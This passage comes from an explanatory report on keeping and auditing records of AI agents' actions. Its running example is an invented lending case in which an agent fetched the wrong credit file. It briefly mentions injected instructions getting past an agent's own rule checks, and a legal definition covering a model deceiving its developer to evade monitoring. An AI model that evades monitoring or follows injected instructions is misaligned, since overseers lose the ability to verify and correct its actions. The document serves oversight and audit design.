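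The case shows why a company should decide in advance who is responsible for an agent's answers. It's weaker evidence that companies need new logs. The passenger had a screenshot of the conversation, and the correct policy was on the airline's website, so the tribunal could decide the case without a record of handovers or checkpoints. A log entry naming the chatbot as the decision's owner wouldn't have helped the airline either, because ownership was a legal question.

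The paper calls event logs alone "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work of this kind, but this is an interpretation of Article 12, which doesn't mention handovers of authority or final responsibility. Article 14 and the deployer's duty to assign oversight support the argument better. The paper's two illustrations also can't show that companies using the schema have fewer failures. Still, most of the six records are easy to keep, and the lender could add them to its existing trace. It shouldn't replace the trace with them, because none of them would contain the text of the old note.

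*Agentic process evidence* quotes a requirement from a voluntary security standard by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Under it, audit logs of an AI system's security-critical actions must include who approved the action, when, with what parameters and with what result.

### US and financial rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 12. What a company must record depends mainly on its industry:

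| Rule or guidance | Whom it concerns | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Banks that the Federal Reserve supervises | Guidance |
| Regulation B | Lenders of all kinds | Binding |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | US broker-dealers | Explains existing rules and adds none |
| EU trading rules and ESMA's texts on them | Investment firms in the EU | The rules bind, the texts are guidance |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US health plans, most health providers, and contractors that handle their patient data | Binding |
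| State frontier AI laws | Developers of the most advanced models | Binding |

SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on managing the risks of models, doesn't cover agentic AI, so a bank can't use it as a checklist for its loan agent's records. The agent is still subject to other laws and to bank examiners' questions.

Regulation B affects the lender's agent more directly. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them, and the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender used. The regulation doesn't require a trace of the agent's actions, but without one the lender would have to rely on the model's own explanation.

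Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets applicants check a refusal against a source outside the lender. If the refusal relies on a credit report, the lender must name the bureau that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy. C-71's copy would show no default, which would be good evidence that something had gone wrong.

FINRA, the body that oversees US broker-dealers, discussed agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. Its concerns include agents that act beyond their authority and chains of steps that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, how to track its actions and decisions, and where a person should step in. For generative AI as a whole, it mentions storing prompts and outputs and tracking which version of a model the firm used. These are suggestions, but a firm's duties to supervise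 its business and keep records still apply when an agent does the work.

EU trading rules are more specific about attribution. An investment firm's records must identify the person or algorithm responsible for each investment decision, so a firm can't log an agent's trades under a generic company account. In a 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) told firms to document how their AI reaches decisions, which data and algorithms it uses, and any changes to these. ESMA's 2026 briefing on algorithmic trading is for national supervisors and covers how they apply the existing trading rules. Neither document creates separate logging rules for agents.

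### Health records

The HIPAA Security Rule requires the organizations it covers to record activity in systems that hold patient data, including when an agent opens a patient's file. They must also review these records regularly.

The same rule requires a unique identifier for each user of such a system. If a hospital's scheduling agent uses a nurse's login to open 400 files overnight, the log will show that the nurse opened them, and nobody will be able to separate the agent's actions from the nurse's. The hospital should give the agent its own account and record which employee or process started each run. Like Article 12, though, the rule doesn't specify which prompts or tool arguments a hospital must store.

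### Incident reports from frontier developers

State laws on frontier AI apply to the companies that develop the most powerful models, so a lender that only pays to use one does not have to report under them.

*New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, compares the main laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time.

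California defines a critical incident narrowly. The definition covers certain deaths and injuries, such as those resulting from loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could hardly discover such deception without records of what its agents did. A bad loan decision like A-1042 falls far short of this definition, so these laws will provide very little information about everyday failures of agents.

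### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. The framework has four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists traceability and auditability among the framework's requirements, but the framework is voluntary, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law. Its advice addresses engineering problems more directly than Article 12 does. For example, it recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data, and requiring a person to approve actions at set checkpoints. For the lender, limiting access would mean the narrower `get_credit_report` permission that would have blocked the call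 for C-77.

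## Turning records into evidence an auditor can test

The lender's traces describe what its agent did, but a description doesn't show that the lender kept to a rule. To turn traces into evidence of compliance, the lender has to connect a requirement to a control that meets it, a record that the control leaves each time it operates, and a test that an outsider can repeat. Suppose that after A-1042 the lender adopts three requirements:

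| Requirement | Control | Record | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loan officer reviews every refusal | The loan system saves a refusal only if a signed-in officer has approved it for that application | The login system's entry for the approval, with a copy of what the officer's screen showed | List every refusal in the loan database and look for an earlier approval of the same application and outcome |
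| The agent reads only the applicant's own credit file | The credit-report tool compares the requested reference with the current application and blocks a mismatch | The tool's log of both references, and the credit bureau's list of requests with their application numbers | Compare every reference on the bureau's list with the application it was for |
| The lender logs every decision | The loan system saves a decision only after the trace store confirms that it has the record | The trace, the confirmation and the loan database entry | Match the loan database and the traces in both directions |

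The logging control follows the same principle as Shaw's approval service, which stores each decision before returning it. The drawback is that lending stops whenever the trace store is down.

These requirements are still too loose to test. For example, application A-1058 named a guarantor, and a legitimate check of the guarantor's file would violate the second requirement as written. A testable version might require that every credit report the agent fetched from the bureau between January 1 and March 31 belonged to the applicant or to a guarantor named on the application at the time.

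*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* allows three verdicts on such a claim:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the records cover every relevant action, and each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** anything else, in which case the auditor names the missing record.

A claim is much easier to contradict than to support. A single refusal with no logged approval contradicts the claim that officers review every refusal, provided that the approval log is complete. If the log has lost an hour of entries, an auditor cannot tell whether an officer approved a refusal from that hour.

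An auditor also needs to know which system recorded the approval. In the chapter's invented example, an agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation of an email, but the separate server that issues permissions had no matching entry. The email broke the firm's policy, which required that entry. The lender should likewise count only approvals in the login system, since the harness could log an approval that nobody gave.

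### Design and operation

A control has to be well designed and work throughout the period the claim covers. Financial auditors already test for both. Under the *AS 2201 ARM Amendment* from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, auditors state in their report that they tested "the design and operating effectiveness" of financial controls.

To test the design of the credit-file control, the auditor can read the tool's code and then request C-77's report for A-1042 on a test copy. If the tool blocks the request, the comparison works. But an engineer might have switched the comparison off for three days in February during an outage, and the test copy would not show that. To test the control's operation, the auditor needs the tool's change history and records from the whole quarter.

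A control can also operate perfectly and still be badly designed. If the tool had compared the requested reference with the agent's notes instead of with the application, it would have allowed the request for C-77 and logged a successful check.

Automated scans of an agent's code or settings examine only design. Nian and colleagues report that a scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. The findings concern weaknesses in the code and don't show whether anybody exploited them.

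Scans for excessive permissions are still crude. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reports a test of five rules for identifying agents with more access than their tasks needed. On 1,187 agent configurations, the rules had an F1 score of 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging every configuration.

### Checking that the records are complete

PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, distinguishes between occurrence, which means that recorded transactions really happened, and completeness, which means that the records include every transaction. To test both, the auditor has to match the lender's traces with outside records in both directions. Here are the results for an invented day:

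| Comparison | Matched | Unmatched | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the loan database, looked up in the traces | 9,788 of 9,800 | 12 | The lender lost the trace, or an employee used the agent's account |
| `record_decision` calls in the traces, looked up in the loan database | 9,788 of 9,791 | 3 | The decision didn't save, or the trace is false |
| Requests on the bureau's list, looked up in the traces | 9,896 of 9,900 | 4 | A request bypassed the logging, or other software used the same account |
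| `get_credit_report` calls in the traces, looked up on the bureau's list | 9,896 of 9,898 | 2 | The tool returned a stored copy, or the two systems dated a request near midnight differently |

The auditor should match individual entries as well as totals. The traces have three extra calls, which partly offset the 12 missing ones, so the loan database has only nine more decisions than the traces even though there are 15 discrepancies.

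The bureau should send its list directly to the auditor. According to AS 1105, evidence an auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. If the list comes through the lender, the auditor should check whether the lender has changed it, or test the lender's controls over such files.

The matching program needs a test too, because a program that accepts everything would also report no discrepancies. One simple test is to run it on records that shouldn't match. When Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean agent records with the outside ledger of a different run, their program correctly flagged all 199. The lender's auditor could do the same with the bureau's list from another day.

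A-1042 would pass all four comparisons, so the auditor still has to compare each reference with its application.

### Testing a sample of decisions

Software can check every decision for a missing trace or the wrong customer's file. AS 1105 gives automation as one reason to test a whole population instead of a sample. Sampling is more useful for checks that need a person, such as whether the loan officer's screen showed enough information to review a refusal properly.

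Suppose the auditor draws 60 decisions at random from the quarter's refusals and finds no exceptions. If a share *p* of all the refusals were faulty, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The highest rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

If the lender refuses 2,000 applications a day, a sample of 60 reviews with no exceptions is therefore consistent with up to 97 faulty reviews a day. One exception in the sample would raise that limit to 7.7% of reviews.

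To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would need 299 decisions without an exception, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. A limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 decisions and about 250 hours.

These figures assume that the auditor draws the sample at random and recognizes every exception in it. Under AS 1105, an auditor can't project results from hand-picked cases onto the other decisions. The sample should also come from the loan database, because a sample of traces would miss any decision that has no trace.

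### Ranking the evidence

Ren and colleagues adapt auditors' ideas about evidence to trading agents. They rank evidence by its source (declared, observed or inferred), its support (an observation, a check against a rule, or an experiment) and its integrity (whether it is self-reported, independently observed or tamper-evident). Applied to A-1042, their five levels look like this, from weakest to strongest:

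| Level | Evidence about A-1042 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Management representation: the agent's own reasoning and confidence | The final message, which blames the applicant's recent default | It is false |
| Internal records | The trace, with the request for C-77 | The lender's own software wrote it |
| Re-performance and stress testing | Replays with each customer's credit report | The agent doesn't always repeat its decisions |
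| Model inspection | Activity inside the model when it chose C-77 | The lender can't observe it in a rented model |
| External confirmation | The bureau's record of the request for C-77 | It doesn't show why the agent made the request |

"Management representation" is an auditing term for what a company's managers tell the auditor. The comparison fits because an auditor listens to managers but doesn't accept their word as proof. Ren and colleagues recommend that every stage of an agent's work have at least one source of evidence from the top three levels, none of which the agent controls.

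AS 1105 requires evidence to be both relevant and reliable, and the ranking helps only with judging reliability. The bureau's list is at the top of the ranking but can't show whether a loan officer reviewed the refusal, while the lender's own login record can. AS 1105 also warns that more evidence of the same type doesn't make up for poor quality, so additional explanations from the agent can't replace a record from the bureau.

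Strong evidence can cover less than it seems to. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a service that hashed web pages. In 74 cases it stopped at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes, so it may have hashed only part of the page. Such a hash can be correct and tamper-evident but still mislead a reader who thinks it covers the whole page.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why. The lender's auditor should ask the bureau for the same details, since a list cut off at 5,000 requests without notice would make the second half of the day look unrecorded.

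### Using a model as the auditor

People can't read 10,000 runs a day, so Ren and colleagues propose an audit sub-agent. Their design has three layers:

1. Ordinary software keeps the decision records, replays decisions and reconciles the agent's books with outside records.
2. A language model reads this evidence, picks out cases, reconstructs timelines and drafts findings. It can't change any records, and it comes from a different model family from the agent.
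3. A person in internal audit, or a supervisor, reads the cited records and signs off on the findings.

When one model audits another, Ren and colleagues require every finding to cite the records behind it and their level in the ranking. They accept the objection that an audit whose conclusions don't rest on records only adds another unverified account.

Citations help only if somebody checks them. Dai and colleagues had three models examine records of coding agents and quote the passages behind their answers. Between 4% and 15% of the quotations, depending on the model, did not appear in the records. The models also overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how often something beyond the agent's own words supported their evidence. Software can catch an invented quotation by searching the records for it, and can label who wrote each passage, so the lender shouldn't leave either job to the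 sub-agent.

A different model family reduces the risk of shared blind spots but doesn't remove it. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a standard formula for the number of independent opinions that *n* auditors provide when the correlation between their mistakes is *ρ*:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

They cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 1/0.44, or about 2.3, independent votes. Those judges scored generated text rather than audits, so the figure for auditors may be quite different.

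Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often an audit would catch faults the agent had missed. An internal team using ordinary logs and a second agent from the same family would catch 5.9% of two kinds of fault and none of two others. An outside firm using another vendor's model, ordinary rule-checking code and strongly protected records would catch 77 to 90%, depending on the kind of fault. These percentages follow from values the researchers chose, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds, so they illustrate the argument but aren't evidence of how real audits perform.

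For the lender's three requirements, ordinary code should do the matching, because it shares no training with the agent and gives the same answer every time. It can still use the same bad data as the agent. For example, a checker that took the customer reference from the agent's notes would approve C-77's report, just as the agent did. The sub-agent is better suited to reading the cases that fail to match and drafting an explanation for a person to check. Ren and colleagues propose tests of their design but don't report any results, so a lender that tries it should first find out how many planted errors it catches.

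### Tying each action to an approval

An auditor's work is easier if the agent can't act without leaving evidence of its authority. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, propose a design in which the agent can only suggest a financial action, in a fixed format. A separate program checks the suggestion against the agent's identity, its mandate, the current policy and any human approval that the policy requires. If the checks pass, the program issues a token for that exact action. The system that carries out the action accepts the token only if it is genuine, unexpired and unused, and matches the action in every detail.

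With this design, a loan officer's approval to refuse application A-1042 would work only once and only for that application. The auditor could also match each saved refusal to one token and one approval.

The researchers compared three designs on 48 invented cases from treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. Of these, 36 were attempts at unauthorized action, 8 were valid requests, and 4 tested what happened when the agent paid for a service and never received it.

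| Design | Unauthorized actions accepted | Valid requests accepted | Evidence fields recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 38.5% |
| The agent's own software checks the rules first | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 53.8% |
| A separate program authorizes each action | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 100% |

The 20 failures in the middle row came from outdated policies, injected instructions, changes made after the check, and reused approvals. That design had no defence against the last two, so it was certain to fail those cases.

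Gong and colleagues present this as a test of the mechanism only. They used no live model, wrote both the designs and the attacks, and did not test stolen keys, colluding employees or a compromised authorization program. The results show that the program worked as designed, but not how often it would stop unauthorized actions at a real lender.

The design would have stopped the request for C-77's file only if the policy required comparing it with the application. It would also have let the refusal through if a loan officer had approved it from a screen that didn't show whose report it was.

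### What good records leave open

The lender's records could show that the agent refused every applicant with a default in the past 12 months and nobody else, but not that this rule is lawful or fair. If the outcomes reveal that the rule affects one group more than another, deciding whether the difference is justified takes legal and moral judgment. Checks on individual agents can also miss a wider problem. Ren and colleagues describe simulations of credit decisions in which every agent passed its own fairness check while the agents as a whole disadvantaged one group.

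An approval record shows that somebody used an officer's account to approve a refusal, not that the officer thought about it. Timing helps a little. An officer who approved 400 refusals in an hour can't have read them properly, but one who took ten minutes over each may have been doing something else. How often the officer catches planted errors is better evidence, though it concerns the officer's general habits and not the review of A-1042.

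Records also can't prove that no unlogged action took place. The bureau's list covers every request to that bureau, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had read an old copy of C-77's report in a shared folder. The lender can reduce this risk by closing off other routes. Dai and colleagues did this in 84 runs with coding agents, confining them to a network whose only exit was a logging program, and no other outside connection succeeded. If the lender did the same, the auditor would have to test that the restriction had stayed in place all quarter.

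These methods have had little public testing in real audits. Of the research on trading agents that Ren and colleagues classified, only the test by Gong and colleagues and Khatchadourian's work on replay deal with audit, incident review or examination by a supervisor. Both used simulated tasks, so they don't show how an agent's logs would hold up in a real audit or enforcement case.

The lender can rehearse an audit. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* suggests planting known violations in a complete set of records, then deleting some fields, whole records or the outside record to see whether an auditor still reaches the right verdict. It also recommends counting how often the auditor correctly answers "undecidable" and how often they report a violation that never happened. The lender could start with a copy of A-1042's records and delete the bureau's entry for C-77.
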